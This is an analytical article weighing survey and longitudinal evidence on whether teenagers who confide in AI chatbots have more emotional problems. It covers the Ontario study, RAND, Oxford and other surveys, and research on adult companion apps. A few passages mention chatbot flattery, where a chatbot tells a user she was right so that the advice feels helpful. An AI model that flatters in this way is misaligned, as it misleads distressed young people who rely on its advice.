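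The wording of the questions makes it even harder to tell whether the chatbot use or the emotional problems came first. The emotional items normally cover the past six months, while the chatbot question seems to have had no time limit. A student who asked ChatGPT about a quarrel in grade 8 and became anxious in grade 10 could fall in the same cell of the table as one who had been anxious since grade 5 and first tried a chatbot last week.

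Students also reported their chatbot use and their symptoms in the same sitting, so a habit of hiding things would affect both answers. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 students have confided in a chatbot, and that 40% of students have emotional problems whether or not they have done so. Suppose also that 200 of the 1,000, with the same rates of chatbot use and problems as the rest, deny both. Of the other 800, 200 report chatbot use, and 80 of these (40%) report problems. The remaining 600 report no chatbot use, and 240 of them report problems. Adding the 200 who deny both gives 800 apparent non-users, of whom 240 (30%) report problems. The prevalence ratio is 1.33, even though chatbot use and emotional problems are unrelated in this example.

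One in five students is a large share to deny everything in an anonymous survey. Students who did so would probably also deny being lonely, so adjusting for loneliness would remove some of the error. But a smaller group of such students could still account for part of an excess of only 26%.

The data also come from only four school boards, which limits some of the results more than others. The shares of students who confide in chatbots and who have emotional problems may well differ elsewhere, and the screening figures would then change too. In a region where only 15% of students are above the threshold, if a chatbot question worked as it did in Ontario, just 31% of the students it flagged would be above the threshold. The ratio between users and non-users may vary less, but it could shrink as confiding in chatbots becomes more common and the students who do it become more like other students.

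Bonnesen told B.T. that it is reasonable to draw parallels with Denmark, despite the differences between the countries and their schools, because the Ontario results look strikingly like those of an earlier Danish study. Similar results in two countries make it less likely that the link is specific to the four Ontario school boards. But they aren't evidence that chatbots cause emotional problems, because lonely and bullied teenagers in Denmark may turn to chatbots for the same reasons as those in Ontario.

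### What the researchers and the headlines said

"This doesn't mean that AI is causing these struggles," Bonnesen said in the university's statement. CBC's story, which Longwoods reposted in part, included a similar caution from Vaillancourt right after the "twice as likely" figure.

The White Hatter predicted that headlines would nevertheless turn the result into a claim that chatbots cause mental health problems in children. الإمارات اليوم's *دراسة تحذر* (2026), an Emirati newspaper story that drew on the *New York Post*, came close. Its full headline translates as "Study warns: AI chatbots threaten children's mental health". "Threaten" presents chatbots as the cause, although the newspaper's own summary mentions only a worrying association. The headline is also about chatbots in general, while the main result was about students who used them for emotional support or personal advice.

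Other newsrooms were both brief and accurate. El Litoral reported in its headline that a study of nearly 40,000 children had found a link with emotional problems. The Taiwanese story by 林 ran under a headline about distress being more noticeable among users, and 林 explained in the text that the study could not establish the direction of cause.

Some reports exaggerated what the students had done. MacFarlane (2026), in *As more teens turn to AI for emotional support*, wrote that one in five had turned to chatbots for "mental health advice", but the question also covered advice about friends and parents.

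The university's statement also uses stronger wording than the measures support. It opens with young people "leaning on" chatbots, which suggests a habit, but the published comparison includes anyone who had used one for emotional support at all. It also refers to "serious emotional problems", although a student can reach the threshold for these by answering "sometimes" to all seven questions.

Bonnesen added in the statement that young people who turn to AI for emotional support may not have enough human contact and support. This fits the unadjusted results, since the students who confided in chatbots were lonelier and felt they mattered less. It fits less well with the 26% difference that remained after adjustment, because that figure comes from comparing students who reported similar loneliness and mattering. Either the questionnaire missed some of their loneliness, or something else accounts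 for the difference.

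## Other surveys: how many young people do this, and whether the link recurs

Estimates of how many young people ask chatbots for emotional support range from about one in forty to one in three. Among teenagers, estimates differ most within England. The Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence, surveyed nearly 11,000 teenagers in England and Wales. Its report, *AI and Teenagers*, found that 25% said they had used an AI chatbot for mental health support in the past year. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) put the figure at 2.7%.

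The US research institute RAND has twice surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 about using AI for mental health. The share who had done so was 13.1% in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) and 19.2% in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026). Estimates for young adults tend to be higher. A study by researchers at Rutgers and Harvard put the figure at 34.1% for Americans aged 18 to 24, according to *More than 1 in 3 US young adults report using generative AI* (Wong, 2026). The figure was one in four at one British university, according to *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (University of Bath, 2026).

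| Survey | Who answered | When | What counted as a yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues, first RAND survey | 1,058 people aged 12–21, US | February–March 2025 | Ever sought advice or help from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| McBain and colleagues, second RAND survey | 1,009 people aged 12–21, US | November 2025 | Ever turned to an AI chatbot for mental health advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
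| Okechukwu and colleagues | 24,132 students aged about 11–18, England | February–May 2025 | Chose "AI/LLM platforms (e.g. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot)" as a source of mental health support in the past year | 2.7% |
| Youth Endowment Fund | Nearly 11,000 people aged 13–17, England and Wales | 2025 | Used an AI chatbot for mental health support in the past year | 25% |
| Rutgers and Harvard, in Wong | Adults aged 18–24, US | Published 2026 | Used a generative AI chatbot for mental health support, ever or in the past month | 34.1% ever, 27% in the past month |
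| University of Bath | 2,020 students at one university, England | Published 2026 | Used generative AI for mental health support in the past six months | 25% |

Ontario's 21% falls in the middle, although that survey's question also covered advice about friends and family.

### Why the estimates differ

The time window seems to matter less than one might expect. The Rutgers and Harvard researchers found that 34% had used a chatbot this way at some point in their lives and 27% had in the past month. The gap would probably be wider among teenagers, because more than half of the users in RAND's second survey said they hardly ever asked a chatbot for this kind of advice.

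Age matters more. In that survey, 10% of those aged 12 to 14 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, compared with about 18% of those aged 15 to 17 and 24% of those aged 18 to 21. Some of the youngest have never used a chatbot at all. NPR reports that in a survey by the online-safety group Common Sense Media, nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used one, rising to nearly three quarters by age 13.

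Some samples are also unusual. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 40% of the first-year applied psychology students surveyed had used chatbots this way. The same paper cites a study from early 2024 in which only 5% of 428 American students had done so. Chatbots spread quickly between the two studies, but psychology students may also be more willing than most to try mental health support and to admit it.

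The wording of the question can change the result severalfold. Arthur Bran Herbener and Malene Flensborg Damholdt asked 1,599 students at 15 Danish high schools whether they had had "friend-like" conversations with a chatbot in the past month. According to *Do chatbots fill a social void?* (Dolan, 2025), 234 students (14.6%) said yes. But the researchers also asked the students to describe these conversations, and most were practical, including help with schoolwork. Only 39 students (2.4%) had conversations the researchers classed as social or emotionally supportive.

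Five out of six yes answers in Denmark were about something other than what the researchers meant. "Friend-like" is an especially vague term, and a question about feeling sad or nervous should produce fewer such mistakes. But RAND's first survey didn't ask what kind of advice people had sought, so nobody can sort its yes answers the same way.

The highest figure for schoolchildren comes from an even looser question. The Jed Foundation (2026) surveyed more than 5,500 American middle and high school students and found that nearly three in five had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. A girl who spent the evening after a miserable day making silly pictures with an image generator could truthfully say yes, even if she never asked AI for help with her sadness. Two other figures from the survey are closer to what most people mean by emotional support. Nearly a third of the students used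 AI for advice about relationships or solving problems, and just over one in ten talked to it for companionship.

### The two English surveys

The figure from one English survey is nine times the figure from the other, although both covered mental health support in the past year and were conducted in or around 2025.

The students in the Oxford study were somewhat younger, with an average age of 14, and 56% were in the first stage of secondary school, which covers ages 11 to 14. Even if all 662 students who had used a chatbot for support were among the older 44%, the rate in that older group would be only about 6%.

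The Oxford team also collected its answers between February and May 2025, and chatbot use was growing fast. If use rose by half between then and the charity's survey, as it did between the two RAND surveys, the 6% would become 9%. Most of the gap remains even with both of these generous assumptions.

Okechukwu and colleagues think their figure is low because of how their survey presented the question. Many surveys ask young people how they use AI and list mental health support as one of the uses. The Oxford survey instead asked students where they had got mental health support and listed AI as one of the sources, along with websites, school staff and specialist services. A boy who had asked ChatGPT why his girlfriend was ignoring him might well say he had used it for emotional support if asked about his chatbot use. He is less likely to think of that conversation when reading a list that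 includes specialist mental health services. The term "AI/LLM platforms" may also have put off some 12-year-olds, although the examples in brackets would have helped.

The charity's question was probably easier to say yes to. More than half of its teenagers (53%) reported some kind of online mental health support in the past year, which suggests that they understood the term broadly. The charity's summary doesn't include the full question or the recruitment method, so recruitment could also account for some of the gap. The Oxford survey had recruitment problems too, since its schools were mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, and a quarter of the students who agreed to take part never reached the question about AI.

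The two figures therefore seem to measure different things. Perhaps one English teenager in forty thinks of a chatbot as a source of mental health support, but possibly one in four have used one in a way they will describe as mental health support when asked about it directly. The Ontario question, which didn't mention mental health, is closer to the second measure.

### What RAND's second survey adds

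The second RAND paper dates the first survey to 2024 and describes the rise from 13.1% to 19.2% as taking a year. The first paper dates that survey to February and March 2025, so the rise took about nine months. The margin of error on the difference is at least three percentage points either way, so a real increase is likely but its size is uncertain.

Nearly all of the increase came from people who rarely ask. In the first survey, 65.5% of users sought advice at least monthly, which is 8.6% of everyone surveyed. In the second, 42.8% did, which is 8.2% of everyone. The share who had asked but did so less than monthly rose from 4.5% to 11%. It was also mostly the younger people who changed. The published figures imply that use among 12- to 17-year-olds roughly doubled, from 8% to 16%, while use among 18- to 21-year-olds rose only from 22% to 24%. (The first survey had just 147 people in the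 older group, so its figure is imprecise.)

This pattern would be expected if chatbots were spreading to new and younger users, who try them once or twice at first. But the researchers also changed the question, adding "stressed" to the list of feelings and Character.AI and Meta AI to the examples. A 15-year-old who had once asked ChatGPT whether he would pass a chemistry test might say no to the first version and yes to the second. The new wording could therefore also have increased the number of occasional users, the group that accounts for the rise.

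Daily use was rare. Of the users in the second survey, 5.8% asked for mental health advice daily or almost daily, 10.8% at least weekly and 26.3% at least monthly. The sample included fewer than 200 users, so the daily or almost daily group was roughly ten people. Black users' odds of asking at least monthly were 5.45 times those of white users, but there were only 16 Black users, and the confidence interval runs from 1.44 to 20.66.

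In the American survey, a quarter of users called the advice very helpful, two thirds called it somewhat helpful and 8.3% called it not helpful. In England, 55.9% of users in the Oxford survey called the support helpful. Much of this difference may come from the response options. The American scale had two favourable answers, one unfavourable answer and no neutral one. The English scale included "neither helpful nor unhelpful", which 31.4% chose. Many of those students would presumably have chosen "somewhat helpful" on the American scale. The share of users who found the support unhelpful was similar in the two countries, at 8.3% in the United States and 12.8% in England.

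Neither result shows that the advice was good. McBain and colleagues point out that users may be responding to flattery. For example, a girl who asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister may find a reply helpful because the answer is yes.

Most users (63.3%) had told nobody that they asked chatbots for mental health advice. About 28% had told a friend and 16.4% a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. It is hard to tell how worrying this is, because the researchers knew of no study that measured in the same way how often young people tell their parents about ordinary counselling. Many teenagers would not mention looking up "panic attack" in a search engine either. Those who hide their chatbot conversations may also be talking to a parent about the problem itself.

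Among people who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the past six months, 27.7% had asked a chatbot, while the published percentages imply about 17% for everyone else. The odds ratio was 1.89 (confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03) after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and region. The researchers didn't measure symptoms, but people who see a physician about their mental health usually have some, so this is indirect evidence of the same link as in Ontario. It is also evidence against the idea that chatbot users avoid doctors. However, because only 21% of the sample had spoken to a physician, about 70% of the chatbot users had not done so.

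### Does the link with distress recur?

The link with emotional problems appears in nearly every survey that asks about emotional use. Its size is harder to compare across surveys because the researchers measured different problems, and several of the published accounts report only that a difference exists, not how large it is.

The Oxford survey is the most informative for teenagers. Okechukwu and colleagues measured anxiety and depression with a 25-question scale and adjusted for factors including gender, ethnicity, loneliness, bullying, self-harm, food insecurity, and parents' mental health and substance use. A student who scored one standard deviation higher had 1.46 times the odds of having used AI for mental health support (confidence interval 1.32 to 1.62). One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average student and one with more symptoms than five out of six others.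 Students who were often lonely had 1.58 times the odds, and those who had ever harmed themselves had 1.39 times the odds.

A rough conversion puts the English result on the same scale as the Ontario one. If symptom scores follow a bell curve and the top 35% of students are above the threshold, as in Ontario, students above it would score about 1.6 standard deviations higher, on average, than students below it. The English odds ratio between the two groups would then be about 1.46^1.6, or 1.8. The adjusted Ontario percentages, about 58% against 46%, give an odds ratio of 1.6.

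The two results are surprisingly close, given how different the surveys are. The Oxford team also adjusted for bullying and two kinds of trouble with parents, possible confounders that don't appear in the published accounts of the Ontario study, and still found a clear link. But the way they asked about chatbot use may have strengthened the link, because a student who describes a chatbot as mental health support probably has more symptoms than one who just asked it about a quarrel.

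In England, too, distress was not the strongest predictor of chatbot use. After the same adjustments, Asian students had 3.27 times the odds of white students. So chatbot use depends on more than how bad a student feels. Language, stigma or difficulty in getting other help might explain the difference.

In Denmark, the 39 students who had supportive conversations with chatbots were lonelier and felt less supported by other people than both non-users and students who used chatbots for practical purposes. They tended to start these conversations when they felt lonely, were in a bad mood or wanted to confide in someone. Dolan gives no effect sizes, and with only 39 students any estimate would be imprecise. He also writes that frequent social users did not necessarily become lonelier over time, but the researchers questioned the students only once, so they could not measure change.

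The American school survey covers the most serious outcome, a history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (The Jed Foundation, 2026), the charity's October announcement of the full results, reports that this was more common among students who used AI for emotional support, companionship or advice on problems, or when they were having difficult emotions. These students also had poorer mental health and were lonelier. *Students Who Turn to AI for Emotional Support Report Worse Mental Health* (Langreo, 2026), an interview published in *Education Week* two weeks later, appears to concern the same survey. If so, it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

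The preview of the results doesn't show how much worse these students' mental health was. The students came from 21 schools and school districts enrolled in the charity's programmes to improve mental health and prevent suicide. Schools may join such programmes because they have had a crisis, so the share of students with suicidal thoughts may not be typical. This matters less when comparing users with non-users in the same schools. Suicidal thoughts may also have begun before the chatbot use. A 16-year-old who now uses a chatbot but first had such thoughts at 12, before ChatGPT existed, would add to the link even though no chatbot could have contributed to those first thoughts.

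Among university students in Bath, more than a third of those with very low wellbeing had used AI for mental health support, compared with a quarter of all students. In the Youth Endowment Fund's survey, 38% of victims of serious violence and 44% of perpetrators had done so, compared with 23% of teenagers without such experience. Victims and perpetrators also had much worse mental health than other teenagers.

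### Surveys of AI use in general

The link is weaker when researchers ask about all kinds of AI use. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 adults online in April and May 2025. It measured depression with the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, on which 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms. Among daily AI users, 32% scored 10 or more, compared with 26% of everyone else. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.29 (confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46).

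The average difference was about one point out of 27. Compared with people who never used AI, those who used it once a day scored 1.08 points higher and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. One would expect the second figure to be larger if AI use were steadily making people depressed, but both figures are too imprecise to rule this out. Adjusting for social media use did not change the main result. When the researchers separated personal use from use for work and school, only personal use had a significant link with depression.

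Personal use covers planning a holiday as well as talking about a divorce, so the study provides little evidence about emotional support, and even less about young people. The abstract describes the link as stronger among "younger users", but the detailed results show significant links only at ages 25 to 44 and 45 to 64, with the larger odds ratio (1.54) in the older of these groups. The lack of a significant link at ages 18 to 24 isn't good evidence that young adults are unaffected, because only 214 people of that age used AI daily. With so few daily users, a study would miss a real odds ratio of 1.29 more often than not.

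*Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, separates the purposes of AI use in more detail. It found no link between how often students used AI and their depressive symptoms. Using it for chat or emotional companionship, which 19.3% did, was associated with slightly more symptoms (coefficient 0.039). If the coefficient is standardised, as the notation suggests, these students scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher than the others. But the coefficients for writing assistance (0.060) and programming (0.057) were larger, and it seems unlikely that help with code does more emotional harm than confiding in a chatbot. More likely, students who are behind with their work are both more stressed and more inclined to get help with it. Something similar could explain the moderate link between schoolwork use and emotional problems in Ontario.

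Apart from the Chinese result, emotional use is generally linked more strongly to distress than overall AI use is. That counts against the simplest version of the screen-time explanation, in which any time spent with a chatbot is harmful. It doesn't show that emotional conversations are harmful, because people who feel bad have more reason to seek emotional support but no particular reason to use chatbots for other tasks.

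### Do chatbots replace other help?

If chatbots replace parents, friends and counsellors, they could make distress worse even when their advice is reasonable. This is less of a concern if young people also talk to other people.

The best evidence that young people use chatbots in addition to other support comes from the Oxford survey. Of the 662 students who had used AI for mental health support, 92.1% had also had some other kind of support in the past year, and 52 students had used only AI. Nearly half (46.1%) had used formal health or social care services, and about one in six had used only online sources. *OxWell 2025* (Fazel and Patel, 2026), a summary of the same survey, reports that parents and friends were still the sources of help students used most.

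These figures probably make the situation look better than it is. If the Youth Endowment Fund's 25% is roughly right, the 662 students are only about a tenth of those in the sample who had used a chatbot for emotional support. They are the ones who thought of it as mental health support when they saw it listed beside other services, and students who know those services are probably more likely to have used them. The 662 would not include a boy who writes to ChatGPT at night but has never thought of this as getting support, and he may well not be seeing a counsellor either.

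Young people who had both kinds of help in a year could also be using a chatbot in place of some conversations with people. Suppose a girl used to talk to her mother about school every evening and now does so once a month, because she tells the chatbot first and by dinner no longer feels like going over it again. She would still count among the 92.1%. To detect the change, researchers would have to ask how often she talks to her mother now and how often she did before, or what she would have done without the chatbot.

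The evidence that AI replaces human support is weaker than some descriptions of it suggest. The Jed Foundation states that some students use AI in ways that replace human interaction or support, citing the nearly one-third who use it for advice on relationships or problems and the more than one in ten who use it for companionship. But these figures show only how students use AI. Without it, some students who asked for advice about a friend would have asked another friend, and others would have asked nobody.

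Many teenagers have no professional help for a chatbot to replace. The Youth Endowment Fund found that 53% of teenagers with a diagnosed mental health or neurodevelopmental condition, and 71% of those who suspected they had one, were receiving no professional help. Its summary doesn't show whether these were the same teenagers who used chatbots, so it can't establish that chatbots are filling the gap. In the Oxford survey, 63.2% of the AI users said they would have liked additional support, and this was more common among those who were often lonely or had more symptoms.

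Most young people who use chatbots for mental health support seem to have other people to turn to, but a small minority do not. That minority is important despite its size. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* reports that, in a survey by the research organisation Surgo Health, neutral or negative experiences were more common when AI replaced care than when it was part of wider support.

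### What it means that the surveys agree

The agreement between surveys makes it less likely that the Ontario result came from four unusual school boards or from a quirk of the seven questions about anxiety and low mood. A similar link appeared in England, Denmark and the United States, and other researchers found it with longer symptom scales and with questions about loneliness. It would now be surprising if a well-run survey of teenagers found no link at all between emotional chatbot use and distress.

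Repeating a cross-sectional survey doesn't help to separate reverse causation from harm done by chatbots, because both explanations predict the same link. Studies that adjust for additional factors, such as the Oxford survey, do make particular confounders less plausible.

The surveys also share some biases, which combining their results will not remove. As in Ontario, young people who hide both their chatbot use and their distress will create a link wherever they are surveyed. The surveys also leave people out. Only about half of the people RAND contacted answered its first survey, and 58% answered its second. School surveys miss absent students, and Perlis and colleagues relied on people who had signed up to take online surveys. If distressed teenagers who never use chatbots are also the least likely to fill in an on-screen questionnaire, all these surveys will make the link look too strong.

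The wording of the questions causes a less obvious bias. RAND asked whether people had ever sought a chatbot's advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and people who seldom feel that way have had few occasions to do so. Suppose every teenager has a 1% chance of turning to a chatbot on any bad day. Over a year, a boy with five bad days would have a 5% chance of doing so at least once, while a girl with 50 would have a 39% chance. She would be more likely to say yes even though she is no more inclined than he is to use a chatbot when she feels low, and the chatbot has not affected her mood. Asking whether someone has ever sought help with their feelings, as in Ontario, has the same weakness. Researchers could reduce the bias by asking teenagers what they did on their most recent bad day.

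## Studies that follow young people over time

To find out whether distress or chatbot use came first, researchers usually fit a *cross-lagged panel model* to longitudinal data. The model tests both whether earlier distress predicts later chatbot use and whether earlier chatbot use predicts later distress.

### A cross-lagged model with two waves

Suppose researchers question 1,000 students in September and again in March. Each time they record a distress score from 0 to 14 and the number of days in the past month on which the student asked a chatbot for emotional support. They then fit one equation for each March result. With invented numbers, the equations might be:

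March distress = 2 + 0.6 × September distress + 0.05 × September chatbot days

March chatbot days = 1 + 0.5 × September chatbot days + 0.4 × September distress

The first equation compares students who were equally distressed in September. For example, if two girls both scored 6, the predicted March score is 5.6 for the one who never used a chatbot and 6.1, half a point worse, for the one who used one on ten days.

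The second equation compares students who used chatbots equally often in September. If two boys each used one on four days, the equation predicts 4.2 days of chatbot use in March for the boy with a distress score of 3 and 6.2 days for the boy with a score of 8.

The 0.6 and 0.5 are estimates of how much of each student's distress and chatbot use carries over from autumn to spring. The 0.05 and 0.4 are the *cross-lagged* estimates, which link one measure in autumn to the other in spring. They have different units, so researchers usually convert them to standard deviations before comparing them. If the standard deviation is 3 points for distress and 5 days for chatbot use, the estimate from chatbot use to later distress becomes 0.05 × 5 ÷ 3, or about 0.08. The estimate from distress to later chatbot use becomes 0.4 × 3 ÷ 5, or 0.24. In this example, the link runs both ways but is stronger from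 distress to later chatbot use.

### Differences between people and changes within them

A student's September anxiety score may come from an unusually good or bad week, which can make a two-wave model's results misleading. Suppose usually anxious students average 8 and the rest average 4, and on any given day each student is equally likely to score 2 points above or below their own average. Suppose also that chatbots have no effect on anxiety, but 80% of the students who use them are usually anxious, compared with 20% of those who don't.

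The students who score 6 in September are either usually anxious students on a good day or usually calmer students on a bad one. By March, the two groups have returned to their usual averages of 8 and 4. The chatbot users among them now average 7.2 and the others 4.8. This 2.4-point gap exists only because more of the chatbot users are usually anxious, but it could be mistaken for distress caused by chatbot use.

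To avoid this mistake, researchers have to separate lasting differences between people from changes within each person. They can do so with a random-intercept cross-lagged model, which estimates each person's usual level and normally needs at least three waves of data. *Adolescents' offline meetings with online contacts*, for example, used one to test whether a departure from an adolescent's usual level on one measure predicted a departure on another at the next wave. A chatbot study could test whether a girl who uses a chatbot more than usual is later more distressed than usual. Her parents want to know what would happen to her if she used it less, and this test comes closer to answering that than a comparison with other girls would.

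Comparing different people can show a different link from tracking changes within each person. In *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, researchers found practically no link (−0.01) between adolescents' usual social media use and their usual level of depressive symptoms, so any link over time would have had to come from changes within individuals.

### Chinese adolescents in 2022

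The main longitudinal study of adolescents and AI mostly predates ChatGPT. In *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) surveyed 5,057 Chinese students in the spring semester of 2022 and 3,843 of them again that autumn. About 24% dropped out of the study, and those who stayed were 13 years old on average. The researchers measured depression and anxiety with two standard questionnaires, and "AI dependence" with five statements adapted from smartphone addiction scales, such as having tried and failed to spend less time on AI.

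Among students who were equally dependent on AI in spring, those who were more depressed at that time were more dependent on AI in autumn (standardised estimate 0.104). The pattern was similar for anxiety (0.078). AI dependence did not significantly predict later depression or anxiety (0.018 for both).

A rough calculation from the published p-values gives each of those two estimates a 95% confidence interval of about −0.01 to 0.045. So the study is fairly good evidence that AI dependence did not worsen symptoms as strongly as depression increased dependence. A small harm is still possible, because the intervals include values above 0.03, and Huang and colleagues count 0.03 to 0.07 as a small effect.

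The researchers also asked why students used AI, which was their closest measure of affective use. Students who were more depressed in spring were more likely by autumn to use AI to escape their problems or avoid being alone, and less likely to use it to find information. Students who had these emotional motives in spring became more dependent on AI by autumn, while those who used it for information or entertainment did not. However, the estimated effects of depression on dependence were only 0.008 through escape and 0.005 through avoiding being alone, so these motives explain little of the overall link between depression and dependence.

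The results fit the view that distress comes first, but they are weak evidence about Ontario. "AI" in the questionnaire included voice assistants such as Siri and service robots. The definition quoted in the paper also lists ChatGPT and its Chinese rival ERNIE Bot, but no student can have had either in mind in spring, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and ERNIE Bot in 2023. Dependence is also different from use, since a student could ask a chatbot for advice every week without becoming upset when he can't reach it. One of the five statements was about feeling "anxious and upset" without AI, and an anxious student may agree with it more readily whatever AI means to her.

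With only two waves of data, the researchers also couldn't separate changes within students from lasting differences between them. Students who dropped out differed from those who stayed by about a tenth of a standard deviation in depression and anxiety, which is probably too little to change the result much.

### The September 2026 review

Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, reviewed research on depression, anxiety, psychosis, eating disorders, suicidality and behaviour problems. They concluded that the link with chatbot use may run both ways, because distressed adolescents turn to chatbots for companionship, support or escape, and problematic use may then reinforce harmful beliefs and displace relationships with people. They described the evidence as "predominantly cross-sectional", with much of the rest coming from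 case reports.

The review cites only one longitudinal study of depression and anxiety in adolescents, the Chinese study by Huang and colleagues. That study is also its only citation for the claim that, across studies, symptoms more consistently precede AI use than follow it. The review proposes that the effect runs both ways, but it cites no longitudinal study showing that chatbot use makes adolescents more depressed or anxious over time. This is a reasonable hypothesis, supported mainly by theory and by what researchers know about sycophancy and other digital media.

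A second review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, also includes few studies that follow young people over time. It covers six studies on psychological and emotional dependence on AI and describes one as testing cross-lagged links in adolescents. This appears to be the same Chinese study.

Some newer longitudinal studies concern dependence on AI for academic work. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* tested whether people's reliance on AI in their academic activities predicted later distress. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* followed students over three waves and distinguished frequent use, which may simply help them learn, from a need for AI's reassurance. A student who can't hand in an essay until ChatGPT has approved it may well become anxious without having told it anything about her feelings.

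No longitudinal study of adolescents seems to have measured affective AI use itself. Nobody has yet published a follow-up to the Ontario survey that asks the same students the same questions a year later.

### Adults who turn to chatbots for company

More studies have followed adults, and some have measured social or emotional use directly. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. They tested whether chatbot use predicted loneliness and whether loneliness predicted chatbot use. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increased social chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots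 more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

Both results could be true if chatbots affect passing feelings of isolation more than they affect relationships. But the analyses were exploratory, and Folk and Dunn urged caution. Researchers who try several measures are more likely to find a significant result by chance.

*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months and separated seeking advice from uses such as programming and translation. Social uses of ChatGPT, particularly asking questions and seeking advice, were indirectly linked to lower well-being through greater loneliness. The study is unusually relevant because it concerns a general-purpose chatbot, but the advice could have been about any subject, including practical ones. The researchers also modelled how changes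 over the same six months went together, which alone doesn't show which change came first.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. The other 62.9% dropped out, mostly because they had left the website used to recruit them. Among people with equal well-being at the start and equal chatbot use at the end, those who had used Character.AI more intensively at the start did not have significantly lower well-being a year later (−0.03). The claim in the paper's subtitle that sustained AI companionship "predicts" lower well-being overstates this result.

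Lower well-being at the second survey was instead linked to heavier chatbot use at that same survey. Early heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and accounting for this adds another −0.03 to the link between early use and later well-being, for a total of about −0.06. That total is small and hard to distinguish from zero in a sample of 439.

In the researchers' account, chatbot use replaces time with other people and so lowers well-being. But they measured time with other people only at the second survey, so they can't tell this sequence from one in which something else caused all three changes. For example, a man whose marriage broke down a month before that survey might be miserable, see fewer people and talk to Character.AI every night because of the break-up. The researchers' main models also did not test whether low well-being at the start led to heavier chatbot use later.

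A smaller study links emotional use to difficulty controlling one's use of AI. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 149 American adults after a five-week experiment and reached 114 of them again a year later. The researchers scored problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with life, from 1 to 5. People whose social or escape motives for using AI were one standard deviation stronger later scored about a third of a point higher, or nearly half a standard deviation. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties seemed to account for most of this link, but the researchers measured this emotional use only at follow-up, on the same day as problematic use.

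Loneliness before the experiment had almost no correlation with problematic use about 14 months later (0.03), although loneliness at follow-up was correlated with it (0.29). The first result is only weak evidence against the idea that lonely people become dependent on AI, because 114 people are too few to detect an effect as small as the one in the Chinese study, and those who dropped out were more likely to have had a mental health condition (74% against 47%).

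### Replika users on Reddit

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Aalto University in Finland, covers the longest period and uses public Reddit posts instead of questionnaires. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues analysed what 1,984 users of the companion chatbot Replika wrote in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They presented the work at the CHI 2026 conference, according to forumNordic's *AI Companions*.

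The researchers compared these users with people who had posted similar amounts in similar language. One comparison group posted in forums about general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, another in forums about voice assistants, and a third did not post about AI. Software identified posts that showed signs of loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. The researchers then used a *difference-in-differences* estimate, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users. If the share of posts showing loneliness rises from 2% to 4% among Replika users and from 2% to 3% in a comparison group, the estimate is one percentage point.

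The estimates relative to the general-purpose chatbot group were 0.58 for loneliness, 1.28 for depression and 1.39 for suicidal thoughts, apparently in percentage points. Replika users' language also worsened relative to the other two groups. The 28% to 52% figures that forumNordic reports for suicidal language look much larger because they are relative differences between the groups.

forumNordic calls this "genuinely causal" evidence. Yuan and colleagues write that their study cannot establish true causality, because a life event could have affected users at the same time. Someone whose wife dies in March may join a Replika forum in April and write about loneliness for the rest of the year. Matching him with a person who wrote similar posts the year before doesn't help, because his wife was then still alive.

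The researchers collected each user's entire posting history around their first Replika post, so the second year includes posts in Replika forums, where loneliness is a common subject, and the first year includes none. If the researchers left those posts in the analysis, part of the increase may mean only that people had found a place to discuss loneliness.

### What carries over to teenagers

The adults in these studies are older than most Ontario students and use chatbots differently. Only three of the 114 people in the study by Suh and colleagues were aged 18 to 25, and the Character.AI users were 30 on average when they joined. Half of those users had been on the platform for more than a year. Most young people spend only two or three minutes a day on AI apps, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Anne Maheux, PhD, discusses trends in youth adoption of generative AI* (2026), though a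 small group spends hours.

The Reddit study even gives a reason not to treat ChatGPT like Replika. If general-purpose chatbots had the same effect as Replika, Replika users should have differed less from ChatGPT users than from people who did not post about AI. This was true for depression, but for loneliness and suicidal thoughts they differed more from ChatGPT users. However, people who post about ChatGPT on Reddit are probably more interested in the technology than in confiding in it, so the comparison is weak evidence about teenagers who use it for emotional support.

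On Character.AI, people who used chatbots more intensively at the start disclosed more about themselves a year later and used them more for companionship, even compared with people who had started with similar levels of disclosure and companionship use. This is the finding most likely to apply to teenagers, who could similarly move from using a chatbot for homework to using it for companionship. But the study does not show that homework use leads to companionship use, because chatting with a character is already more personal than doing homework.

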